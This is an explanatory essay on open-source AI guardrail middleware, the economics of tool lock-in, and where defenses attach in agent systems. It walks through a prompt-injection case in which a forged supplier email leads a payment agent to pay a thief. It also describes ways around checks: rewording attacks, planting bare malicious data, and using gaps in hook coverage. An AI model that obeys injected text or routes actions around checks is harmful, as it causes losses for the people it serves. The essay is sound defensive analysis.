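# How early open-source safety middleware shapes the architecture of AI defenses

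## What AI safety middleware is and where it attaches

AI safety middleware is software that sits between an AI model and the people, data and tools it works with. It checks, changes or blocks what passes between them. Developers usually call a single check a guardrail. A guardrail might stop a request for bomb-making instructions before it reaches the model, mask a phone number in a reply, or block a payment the model proposes. Much of this software is free and open source. Two of the best-known early packages, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard, date from 2023, when most applications of language models were chatbots.

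Many AI applications now take actions as well as answer questions, and researchers have proposed defenses that need more than the text of a conversation. If developers build their systems around the first free safety tools, those tools may determine where later defenses can attach, and therefore which ones developers use. Engineers have faced similar problems with antivirus products, web firewalls and encryption libraries.

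### How an application calls a model

An application that uses a language model sends it a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which marks it as, for example, the developer's standing instructions, the user's words, or the model's earlier replies. In this basic arrangement, the model keeps no memory between calls, so the application resends the whole conversation each time. OpenAI's format for these requests, Chat Completions, is widely used outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a guide to an open model that Meta released that August, uses the format for copies of the model on the developer's own machine and on a rented server.

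To let the model use tools, the application adds a list of them to the request, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. Hugging Face's example is a weather lookup that takes a city name. The model cannot run the lookup itself, so it outputs a tool call, which is structured text giving the tool's name and arguments. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again. An agent is a model that works in this loop until the task is finished. The harness is the program that runs the loop and manages the messages and tools, and the runtime is the environment where everything executes, including its files, network access and credentials.

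The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page the agent fetches all reach the model as parts of one long text. An outsider who controls the web page can therefore write a sentence that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* distinguishes it from a jailbreak, a malicious instruction meant to override the safety features built into a model. The two are easy to confuse. When Meta launched its first safety tools in December 2023, the software developer Simon Willison complained in *Announcing Purple Llama* that the accompanying material mentioned prompt injection only once, and described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

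### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a small company gives an assistant tools to search its mail, look up a supplier, change a supplier's bank details and pay an invoice. On Friday the bookkeeper asks it to pay everything that is due. The model calls the mail search, and the harness returns three emails. One, apparently from a regular supplier, contains an invoice for 4,800 euros and a note that says the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to update the account number before paying.

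The supplier did not write that email. If the model follows its instructions, it calls the tool that changes the bank details, then the tool that pays, and then tells the bookkeeper that all the invoices are settled. The email is polite, and a supplier that really had changed banks could have sent the same one.

### NeMo Guardrails

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes NVIDIA's toolkit as a proxy between the user and the model. The application calls the toolkit instead of calling the model directly, and the toolkit then calls the model. Developers write their rules in Colang, a modeling language that mixes English with Python-like syntax.

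The original version handled each user message in three steps. First, it had the model translate the message into a short standard phrase, such as "ask about headline numbers" for a question about payroll figures. Second, it looked for a dialogue flow that the developer had written for that phrase. If one existed, the flow determined what to do next; otherwise, the model proposed something. Third, the model wrote a reply based on that decision. Each step depended on the one before, so a reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call to the model.

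Moderation checks ran before and after this process. In each, a model answered a yes-or-no question, first about the user's message and then about the reply. With OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo as the model, Rebedea and colleagues found that the two checks together blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% without them, but also blocked 2% of helpful ones. Their test prompts were messages people type to a chatbot, so the result has little bearing on a forged email. They also advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

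The paper divided rails (the project's word for guardrails) into those that steer the dialogue and those that run custom code. NVIDIA, in the project's documentation, now sorts them into five types by position:

- Input rails act on the user's message, and can reject or alter it. In the invoice example that message is the bookkeeper's request.
- Dialog rails act on the standard phrase and decide whether to call the model, run an action or give a prepared answer. The company could write a flow that answers any request from the bookkeeper to change bank details with an instruction to telephone the supplier.
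- Retrieval rails act on passages that the application fetches and adds to the prompt. The forged email would meet one here if the assistant fetched its mail in this way.
- Execution rails act on what goes into and comes out of the custom actions, or tools. The change of bank details is such an action.
- Output rails act on the reply, here the message that all the invoices are settled.

The toolkit has grown a good deal since. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* now reach version 0.24.1. According to NVIDIA, version 0.17.0, released in 2025, added rails for the tool calls a model emits and for the results that come back. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* explains that the newer of the toolkit's two engines first checks returned tool results together with the user's input. It then calls the model, checks that any tool call has a permitted name and well-formed arguments, and finally runs the output rails on the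 text. If the model returns only tool calls, the text output rails do not run.

NeMo Guardrails is also no longer only a proxy. Red Hat includes it in OpenShift AI, a commercial platform for running models, and its *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* warns that the chat endpoint may modify, drop or overwrite parts of a request. The document suggests that developers who need tool calling call the model directly and send the text to a separate endpoint that only performs checks. An application can call that endpoint at any time, such as when an email arrives.

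### Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, its umbrella project for safety tools and evaluations. Llama Guard is a language model that only classifies text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) started from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. They collected 13,997 prompts and responses labeled by Meta's own testers and trained the model on three quarters of them.

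The input is one block of text with four parts: the task, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and the answer format. The first line of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the violated categories. The original list had six: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Because the list is part of each request, a developer can replace it without retraining the model. Developers who want a stricter or looser threshold can use the probability of the first word as a score.

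The task part specifies whether to judge the user or the assistant. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues believed they were the first to treat moderating user messages and moderating assistant responses as separate problems.

Llama Guard returns a verdict but doesn't act on it. The application controls when to call it and what happens after an "unsafe" verdict, so the company in the example could run it on the bookkeeper's request, the text of each email, or the final reply.

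Llama Guard 3 came in three sizes and, as Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains, adopted hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and can judge images together with text. The later edition of *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists its fourteen default categories. Fraud and scams come under "Non-Violent Crimes", while prompt injection has no category of its own. Meta offers a separate, much smaller classifier for prompt injection, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which labels a string of up to 512 tokens (word fragments) as benign or malicious.

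Llama Guard 4 is still on Meta's developer site, though Meta seems to have shifted its attention elsewhere. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for its open model of August 2026, recommends "additional guardrails" without naming one. For agents, the fuller copy in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives the example of having a human confirm irreversible actions. Other laboratories have released classifiers that do the same job as Llama Guard, including Qwen3Guard, which Qwen (2025) built to grade prompts and responses by level of risk, and the 3-billion-parameter model in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*.

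### The places where a check could act

An integration point is a place in a system where a defense attaches. Some integration points have a hook, a programming interface that calls outside code whenever the system reaches that point. The forged email passes through several integration points before it can trigger a payment.

| Moment | What passes | Checks that could act there |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper makes the request | Typed text | Input and dialog rails; Llama Guard on the prompt |
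| The mail search returns the email | Text from an outsider | Retrieval rails; checks on tool results; Llama Prompt Guard 2 |
| The model processes the conversation | Internal numerical state | An activation probe, a small classifier that reads this state instead of text |
| The model proposes new bank details | A tool name and arguments | Execution rails; checks on tool calls; a harness hook that requires the bookkeeper's approval |
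| The tool runs | A network request with credentials | Runtime limits on files, network and credentials |
| The model reports back | Text for the bookkeeper | Output rails; Llama Guard on the response |

Another defense, information-flow control, does not fit into a single row. It tracks where data came from and restricts what may be done with it. In this case, it would mark the new account number as coming from an email when the email arrives, keep that mark attached to the number, and apply a rule when the model proposes to use the number.

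Different parties can also run the same kind of check. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a 17-product catalog last updated in November 2026, includes a filter at the edge of Cloudflare's network, an Amazon service that applications call, and a Microsoft service that can scan the responses of some tools. Where a defense runs greatly affects what it can inspect and stop.

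### Code and interface

An implementation is the code that does a job. An interface is what other code relies on, such as function names, the layout of configuration files, and the format of responses. Either can change while the other stays the same, but the interface is the part that gets built into other people's systems.

NeMo Guardrails has changed both its implementation and its interface. In version 0.21.0, NVIDIA added a second engine that runs certain input and output rails in parallel. Developers turn it on with one setting, and the library falls back to the old engine if the existing configuration contains something the new one cannot run. This replaced much of the implementation but left the interface unchanged. In the following version, NVIDIA warned that most configurations would keep working but some needed rewriting. Version 0.24.0 removed a parameter that custom checks had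 used to turn their results into decisions, and code that still passes it now fails with an error. The maintainers of an early tool can therefore change its interface, but some people who built on it then have to rewrite their configurations or code.

Nearly everything inside Llama Guard has changed since 2023, but it still gives its answer in the same two-line format. A program that reads only the first line could switch from the first version to the fourth without modification. One that looks for particular category codes would need updating, since the codes now stand for different things. Meta calls version 4 a drop-in replacement for two of the three sizes of version 3. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a wrapper that lets applications call such classifiers, covers version 3 on its documentation page *Llama Guard* but deliberately leaves out version 4, citing the newer model's image-processing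 software. Other code can evidently depend on more than the format of the answer.

Both tools use an older interface, the list of chat messages. NVIDIA made its toolkit's main function resemble OpenAI's Chat Completions so that developers could add the toolkit with only small changes to their code. If most guardrails in 2026 still read messages entering and leaving a model, the format for calling models may explain this better than anything the first guardrail tools did.

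### Two claims to test separately

The idea that early middleware shapes later defenses combines two claims. The first is that an early tool, or at least its interface, remains in wide use after better ones exist. The second is that its interface keeps stronger defenses out.

An early tool can stay in use without keeping other defenses out. The company could keep Llama Guard on its assistant's messages for ten years and still add a rule that no payment goes to an account number taken from an email, because the two would attach in different places and work independently. An interface can also expand to include what it once left out, as NeMo Guardrails did with tool calls two years after its release. But even an abandoned tool could keep some defenses out if every successor copied its format and that format had no room for them.

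The claims also need different evidence. Evidence for persistence could come from comparing usage over time with the quality of the alternatives. Exclusion is much harder to establish, because it concerns defenses that people did not adopt. If the company never uses an activation probe, the reason might be that its guardrail software handles only text, which would support the exclusion claim. But it could equally be that the firm hosting the model gives customers no access to its internal state, the probe costs too much, or nobody at the company has heard of it. No study appears to have separated these explanations for AI safety middleware, so the argument has to rely partly on the economics of standards and the longer histories of other security software.

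## Why an early tool can remain the standard after better ones exist

Some technologies become more useful to each user as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. This effect can keep an early technology in use after better ones exist, even if every user chooses sensibly.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which he developed into a journal article in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each also benefits from everyone who chose the same technology earlier. Nobody owns either technology or can change its price.

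Suppose the natural preference is worth 20 points and each earlier adopter adds half a point.

| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 20 + 0.5 × users of A | 0.5 × users of B |
| Adopter who prefers B | 0.5 × users of A | 20 + 0.5 × users of B |

If *m* is the strength of the preference and *s* is the gain from each earlier adopter, someone who prefers B will still choose A when *s* × (users of A) is greater than *m* + *s* × (users of B). This means A must lead by more than *m*/*s* users, which here is 20/0.5, or 40. Once A leads by 41, every new arrival chooses A, including those who prefer B, so B never gains another user. The same happens in reverse if B gets 41 ahead.

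Until then, each new adopter is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, and on average it takes 41 × 41, or 1,681, adopters for one of them to win. Arthur stressed that even an observer who knew everyone's preferences and payoffs couldn't predict the winner, because the result depends on the chance order in which adopters arrive. If A already has 20 users when B appears, A's chance of winning rises to about 74%, and if it has 41, it is certain to win.

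After that, a small subsidy for B achieves nothing, since A's advantage keeps growing. Arthur noted that a large subsidy could work, but might drive A out instead of restoring a balance.

These results depend heavily on the size of *s*. If each earlier adopter adds only 0.05 points, A needs a lead of more than 400 adopters, and it takes about 160,000 adopters on average for one technology to win. Many software markets never have that many. The benefits may also level off. If other users can never add more than 15 points in total, someone who prefers B by 20 will choose it however popular A becomes. Arthur accepted that both technologies can survive in such cases.

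The size of *s* for safety middleware is unclear. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge. A gauge is more valuable to a railway if connecting lines also use it. One company's guardrail rarely has to work with another's, so the gains from wide use must be indirect. More people find a popular tool's bugs, connect it to other software and answer questions about it online, and a company can more easily hire someone who knows it.

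AI coding assistants may add to these gains, because they learn from existing public code. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research by Twist and colleagues in which the numerical library NumPy appeared in up to 48% of completions, even where alternatives might have suited the task better. If assistants favor familiar guardrail libraries in the same way, early tools would gain users without anyone comparing them with newer ones. But most of the indirect gains probably level off, because the hundredth connector matters less than the fifth, so several guardrail tools may coexist.

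### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known historical case is the typewriter keyboard, whose story the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The printer Christopher Sholes filed for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal typebars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged his alphabetical keyboard to make jams less common. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and competitors were introducing other designs, some without typebars. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer put the letters DHIATENSOR in one row, and those ten letters can spell more than 70% of English words.

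The first touch typists, in the late 1880s, learned on Remington's QWERTY layout. David argued that three conditions then locked it in. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keyboard. The cost of the whole system, including training, fell as more people used the same layout. Typists could not easily unlearn the layout, though manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began offering QWERTY.

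Manufacturers had by then replaced much of the typewriter's original mechanism, but they kept the interface, the keyboard layout Sholes had designed for that mechanism. The layout survived because typists had more to lose from a change than manufacturers did. Developers with hundreds of guardrail rules written in one format would be in much the same position as the typists.

David went further and concluded that the industry had standardized on the wrong system. August Dvorak and a colleague had patented a supposedly faster layout in 1932, and David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse.

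Liebowitz and Margolis gave a shorter account in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). After a long search, they had found a copy of the Navy report. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout for 83 hours, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists, who received further training on QWERTY, improved by 28% from a starting speed of 29 words a minute. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards for the US government, Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself.

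In Strong's 1950s study, ten government typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who received extra training on QWERTY.

Strong's result is good evidence that retraining experienced typists was a waste of money. It doesn't settle which layout a beginner should learn, because everyone in the study already knew QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out two facts that bear more directly on that question. In the 1880s most offices buying typewriters had no typists yet, so a much better layout had a real chance of becoming the standard. Computer users can now change the layout in software, but few have switched to Dvorak's.

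Later research has mostly gone against David's reading. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, found that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), although laboratory participants have no years of training or old code to abandon. David kept the general idea and argued in a later reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, that critics had misread its implications for policy. QWERTY shows that an interface can outlast its original purpose by more than a century, but there is little sign that its users have lost much.

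An early lead can also disappear quickly. Sony's Betamax video recorder went on sale in April 1975, and by the summer of 1977 it had had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. People wanted machines that could play each other's tapes, so increasing returns should have protected Betamax's lead. But according to Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), RCA then brought out a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony had started with one-hour tapes and had only recently reached two hours.

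### When lock-in does harm

In the same paper, Liebowitz and Margolis complained that writers on path dependence kept running different claims together. They separated three degrees:

- **First degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm. A company picks one of two equally good classifiers by chance and sticks with it.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. A company that designed its checks for a chatbot in 2023 might regret the design after giving an assistant access to payments.
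- **Third degree:** people choose or keep an inferior design even though someone knows of a better one, the benefits of changing exceed the costs, and there is a feasible way to do it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome remediable.

The third degree is the useful test for harmful lock-in, because in the other two cases nobody could have done better with what they knew. The test is hard to meet because the burden of switching counts too, including rewriting code, retraining staff and getting other users to move at the same time.

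Suppose 200 companies use guardrail tool A, and a new tool, C, is worth 50 points more to each of them. As before, each company gains half a point from every other user of its tool, but now it benefits from later users as well. A company that moves to C alone gains 50 points and loses about 100, so it stays with A. If all 200 move together, they keep the shared benefits and each gains 50. Now suppose each company would lose 30 points rewriting its code for the move. Moving together would still leave each company 20 points better off, so failing to move would be third-degree path dependence, as long as organizing the move took less than 20 points per company. If each company would lose 70 points rewriting its code, the companies would be right to keep A, even though C is the better tool.

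Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that third-degree path dependence was common. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter receives 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's value grows faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. Arthur's adopters consider only their own immediate payoffs, so they all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people who knew the figures and expected many others to adopt would choose B from the start. Even if adopters were shortsighted, an owner of B could pay the early ones to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They calculated that with 100 adopters expected, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

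Security tools complicate the test because it counts benefits to society as a whole. When an assistant leaks customer records, the customers bear much of the loss, so a company might keep a weak defense because a better one would mostly protect other people. This would be harmful, but companies underinvest in security for that reason even without lock-in.

### Better components and different architectures

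A company with a guardrail usually faces a smaller decision than Arthur's adopters, who choose between whole technologies. It may be deciding, for example, whether to replace one part. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) distinguished between a product's components and its architecture, which is how the components work together. In their example, a better blade or a stronger motor improves a ceiling fan without changing its architecture. A portable fan has mostly the same parts, but they interact differently because the motor now sits in the room, where its size and weight matter.

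Experienced firms can struggle when a product's architecture changes. According to Henderson and Clark, an industry usually experiments with many arrangements until most firms accept one dominant design. Firms then stop studying the alternatives and concentrate on improving the parts, and their routines come to reflect the design they know. In the mid-1950s, RCA's engineers prototyped a portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used technology licensed from RCA to enter the American market with such radios. Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier but took almost eight years to produce a competitive small one, and lost half its market share in the meantime.

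A better classifier is an improved component. If the company with the invoice assistant replaces Llama Guard with Qwen3Guard, the classifier still takes in text and returns a verdict, so a developer can make the change in a small part of the code. Information-flow control changes the architecture, because the mail tool, the harness and the payment tool would all have to handle the marks that record where data came from. The model, the mailbox and the payment system can all stay, but they have to be connected differently. Some components are also new, so this isn't a purely architectural change, but Henderson and Clark regarded their categories as matters of degree.

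The architecture can therefore stay fixed despite vigorous competition among guardrails. Companies could replace their classifiers every year and still attach them in the same place. High switching costs are one possible reason, and the way companies compare products is another. A security team that ranks products by the share of harmful prompts they block will never come across information-flow control, which doesn't classify prompts. Henderson and Clark studied manufacturers, so applying their argument to companies that assemble software is an inference, though a plausible one.

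### What open source changes

Being free helps a tool spread early. A developer can install a free package in an afternoon without asking for a budget, and other companies can include it in their products, as Red Hat did with NeMo Guardrails. In Arthur's model, this is how a technology gets its first 41 users. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argue in *Protocols and Power* (2025) that large AI companies raise switching costs by bundling AI into their other products. Switching costs also build up after installation, even when the license is free. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), which discusses dependence on AI platforms and agent frameworks, lists adapted development processes, acquired skills and complementary tools among the causes.

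It also weakens the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind. The developer of a better free tool can't pay early adopters and then recover the money by charging later ones for the code. NVIDIA can afford to support a free toolkit because it makes its money from chips. A university group with a stronger defense usually has no such business to fund it.

The main counterargument is that open licenses protect users from the tool's owner. In the usual economic account of switching costs, which *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies to AI, a seller invests in attracting customers and then exploits them once they are stuck. If the owner of an open-source project tries this, users can fork the project by copying the code and developing it separately. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) examined three forks that followed unpopular license changes: OpenSearch from Elasticsearch,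 OpenTofu from Terraform, and Valkey from Redis. OpenSearch and OpenTofu succeeded with few or none of the original projects' contributors. But companies backed all three from the start, and a fork of a small guardrail project might not attract similar support.

Forks also tend to keep the old interface, as forks of the encryption library OpenSSL do. Much of their appeal is that users can switch without rewriting their own code. Many independent reimplementations also keep the interface. Coraza, for example, runs rules written for an older web firewall. Open licensing therefore makes it much easier to move away from a tool's owner than from its design. It may even extend the design's life, because an interface can survive after its first maintainer loses interest.

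Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, argued in 2026 that the license on any one component matters less than how easily users can replace it. He credits the success of the Apache web server in the 1990s to an extension layer that let anyone add to it without permission, while Netscape and Microsoft tried to build every feature into their own servers. He sees a similar opportunity in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. But open interfaces don't guarantee a varied market. Moure and colleagues point out that email and the web both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate email and browsers. An open interface can also carry too little information for some defenses. For example, a text-only hook doesn't provide the model activations that activation probes read.

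Switching tools may be getting easier because AI agents can do much of the migration work, although *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that coordination among users is harder to automate. Open licensing probably reduces lock-in to a particular supplier. It could increase or reduce lock-in to an interface, but the faster early spread it allows is a reason to expect an increase.

### Telling lock-in from preference

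Download counts can't show whether users are locked in. A company might keep Llama Guard because replacing it would be expensive, or because it is free and works well enough, and the tool would stay popular in either case.

New projects are a better test of why an early tool remains the standard, because a team building its first assistant has no old rules to convert. If new teams mostly choose a newer design while established teams keep the old one, the established teams are probably staying because switching takes work, particularly if the two groups have similar needs. If new teams also choose the early tool, they may prefer its design or want the help and connectors that come with a large user base. To find out which, researchers would have to test both designs on the same tasks, measuring price, delay and false alarms as well as attacks stopped.

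A sudden drop in the effort of switching would also help show why users stay with an early tool. Suppose someone releases a converter that runs existing guardrail rules on a different system. If many users leave within a few months, the work of rewriting their rules was probably holding them, and if not, they probably had other reasons to stay. Computers created a similar natural experiment for keyboards by making the layout a software setting, but it was an imperfect one because people still had to retrain their fingers.

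The most direct evidence would come from companies that considered migrating and decided against it. A company that tested a stronger defense, measured the benefit and estimated the cost of moving would have the figures needed to apply the three degrees. If the cost exceeded the benefit to everyone affected, staying was the right decision. To establish the third degree, researchers would need to show that a joint move was both worthwhile and possible. They might study a case in which a large cloud provider or a standards body moved many users at once, and check whether those users were better off after paying for the change.

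## What a defense can see and stop from each integration point

Almost any early guardrail tool can support a filter for abusive language, which needs only the text of a message and a way to withhold that message. But a list of chat messages doesn't include the information needed to apply a rule about where an account number came from.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers on agent security, 60 of them on defenses. Most defenses that act while an agent runs attach at one or more of six points.

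| Integration point | What the defense observes | What it can block | Who must grant access | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text entering the model | Requests, retrieved passages, tool results | The model call, or one passage in it | The application's developer or the operator of a model gateway | Almost none for pattern rules; a model call for a classifier |
| Text leaving the model | The reply, sometimes with the conversation | The reply, if the user hasn't already received it | The same people | As above, plus any wait for the complete reply |
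| Proposed tool call | The tool's name and arguments | That call | The harness's developer or the operator of a tool gateway | Almost none for rules; minutes or days for a person's approval |
| Origin of data | Labels that follow values through the program | A call that uses a value from a forbidden source | The developers of the harness and of each tool that handles labels | Little for reading labels; extra model runs in some designs |
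| The model's internal state | Activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text | The rest of the model's output | Whoever runs the model | Usually very little |
| Operating system or network | Files, programs, connections, credentials | Access to a file, server or credential | The administrator of the machine or network | Usually very little; more if a remote service must approve |

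The delay a defense adds depends more on its detection method than on its integration point. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pattern rules run in under a millisecond, but an attacker can get past them by rewording the attack. Checks that call a language model are more accurate, but each call adds delay and cost, and most of the traffic they check is harmless.

### The forged email at each point

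In the invoice example, a check on text entering the model can run on the bookkeeper's harmless request and on the email that the mail search returns. Whether it catches the forgery depends on what the email contains. Kim and colleagues distinguish injected instructions from malicious data, such as an attacker's own payment details. The forger could delete the note about changing banks and print a new account number at the foot of the invoice. Llama Prompt Guard 2 might then correctly label the email benign, because it contains no instruction, and the assistant might still pay the thief.

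A check on the model's reply comes too late to save the bookkeeper's money. The reply says that all the invoices are settled, which is harmless text, and the money has already gone. Reply checks suit harm that lies in the text itself, such as a customer's personal data, but even these checks can run too late. Many applications display a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, part of the documentation for an open-source gateway to many companies' models, explains that the ordinary custom check on replies then runs only after the user has received everything, so it can record a leak but not prevent it. Some of LiteLLM's built-in checks hold back the whole reply until it passes, so the user waits longer for the first word.

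When the model proposes to change the supplier's bank details, a check receives the name of the tool, the supplier's identifier and the new account number. It can reject the call before it runs, for example if the number isn't on a list of verified accounts, or pause the agent and ask the bookkeeper. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent prompts wear people down until they approve without thinking, so the company would do better to ask about new bank details than about every payment. The bookkeeper would also want to know where the number came from, but the tool call doesn't contain that information.

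Information-flow control can supply it, because the mail tool has already labeled the number as outside data. But the number then passes through the model, and anything the model writes after reading the email might reflect it. A cautious system therefore has to label all of the model's later output as outside data too. Kim and colleagues call this label creep, and it can make an agent unusable.

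Some research systems, including CaMeL, avoid label creep by having a planning model that never reads the email choose the tools. The model uses a placeholder for the number, such as "account number in email 2", and the harness later fills in the value with its label still attached. Other systems run the model with and without the email and compare the results, which requires at least one extra run.

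A rule that acts on these labels might accept amounts from emails but take account numbers only from the company's own supplier records. A ban on all outside values would stop the company from paying anyone, because the amounts on genuine invoices also come from emails.

An activation probe might help if the email works by giving the model instructions. Researchers could train one on examples of a model obeying text inside a document and of a model only summarizing it. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. But it may miss an email that contains only a false account number, since the model may process that much like a real invoice. Access is the larger obstacle, because if the company rents its model, the provider would have to run the probe and return the result. A company that runs an open model on its own servers could run the probe itself.

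To the operating system and the network, the payment looks like any legitimate one, an encrypted connection to the bank made with the company's credentials. Rules at this level, which runtimes such as NVIDIA OpenShell enforce, are much better at stopping an agent from uploading the customer list to an unfamiliar server. If the bank offers a credential that pays only approved accounts, and the assistant can't approve new ones, a payment to the forged account number will fail whatever the model has read.

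### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose half of all emails about new bank details are forged, and a check can tell only whether an email reads crudely or normally. Of the forgeries, 85% read crudely, as do 5% of the genuine emails. The check makes the fewest errors by flagging the crude ones. It then misses 15% of the forgeries and stops 5% of the genuine emails, for an average error rate of 10%.

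That 10% follows from a general limit. For any set *A* of things a hook might show, let *H(A)* be the probability that a harmful case produces something in *A*, and *B(A)* the same probability for a benign case. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of *H(A)* − *B(A)* over all *A*. It is 0 if harmful and benign cases look identical at the hook, and 1 if they never look alike. In the example, the crude emails give the largest gap, so TV = 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8.

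Any classifier amounts to a choice of which observations to flag. If it flags the set *A*, it errs on the harmful cases outside *A* and the benign cases inside it. When the two kinds of case are equally common, its error rate is

½ × [1 − *H(A)*] + ½ × *B(A)* = ½ × [1 − (*H(A)* − *B(A)*)].

Since *H(A)* − *B(A)* can't exceed TV, the error rate can't fall below (1 − TV)/2. With TV at 0.8, the minimum is 10%. Randomness doesn't help, because a randomized classifier's error rate is an average of the error rates of deterministic classifiers.

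This proof does not depend on the classifier's size or capability, so a much better language model would have the same floor if it received the same information.

Forgeries make up far less than half of all emails, so this average is a poor guide to daily use. But the same algebra shows that the share of harmful cases missed plus the share of benign cases stopped is at least 1 − TV, however rare attacks are. With TV at 0.8, a check that misses only 1% of forgeries must stop at least 19% of genuine emails. In the example it would stop about 94% of them, because catching the last few forgeries would require flagging nearly every email that reads normally.

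The total variation distance (TV) between genuine and forged messages falls when forgers learn to write like suppliers. It can rise when a hook passes on more information, such as whether the sender's address is genuine. More information never raises the minimum error, because a classifier can ignore what it doesn't need. But if the hook discards information, no classifier attached to it later can use that information. The exclusion claim can therefore be stated precisely as the claim that a text-only interface sets a minimum error for every check that relies on it.

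Nobody seems to have measured these floors for real guardrail interfaces. Good results give an upper bound. If a classifier errs 3% of the time on a fair test with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, the floor is at most about 3%. We learn much less from poor results, because a better classifier might exist.

Origin labels don't remove the limit. The new account number has the same label whether the supplier really changed banks or a thief wrote the email. The two cases can't be distinguished by the label alone, so the rule stops both. The company can accept that because suppliers seldom change banks, and calling the supplier provides information its software didn't have.

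### Checks that an attack can avoid

Even a perfect classifier cannot stop an action that bypasses it. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, the part of a system that decides whether a program may use a resource. It must check every access, be protected from tampering, and be small enough for people to examine thoroughly. Kim and colleagues include the first condition, known as complete mediation, among the principles they recommend for agents.

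Suppose the company has a flawless check on the tool that changes bank details, but the assistant can also run shell commands and has the password to the supplier database. An attacker then only has to persuade the assistant to edit the database directly.

Current agent frameworks have gaps of this kind, and their developers document many of them. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets developers attach guardrails to tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these cover functions that developers define as tools, but not tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and changing files. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. A middle agent that reads company mail would have neither, so OpenAI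 advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the effect.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can call a hook before each tool call. But a user can add a file to a request by typing its name after an @ sign, and by default the file's contents enter the prompt without a tool call. A hook on the file-editing tools won't run when a shell command rewrites the same file. On some Windows machines Claude Code has no Bash tool and runs commands in PowerShell, so a hook that covers only Bash never runs. A hook can have a filter for particular commands, but Anthropic describes the filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for firm rules. One line in a settings file turns off all hooks except those an administrator installs through centrally managed settings.

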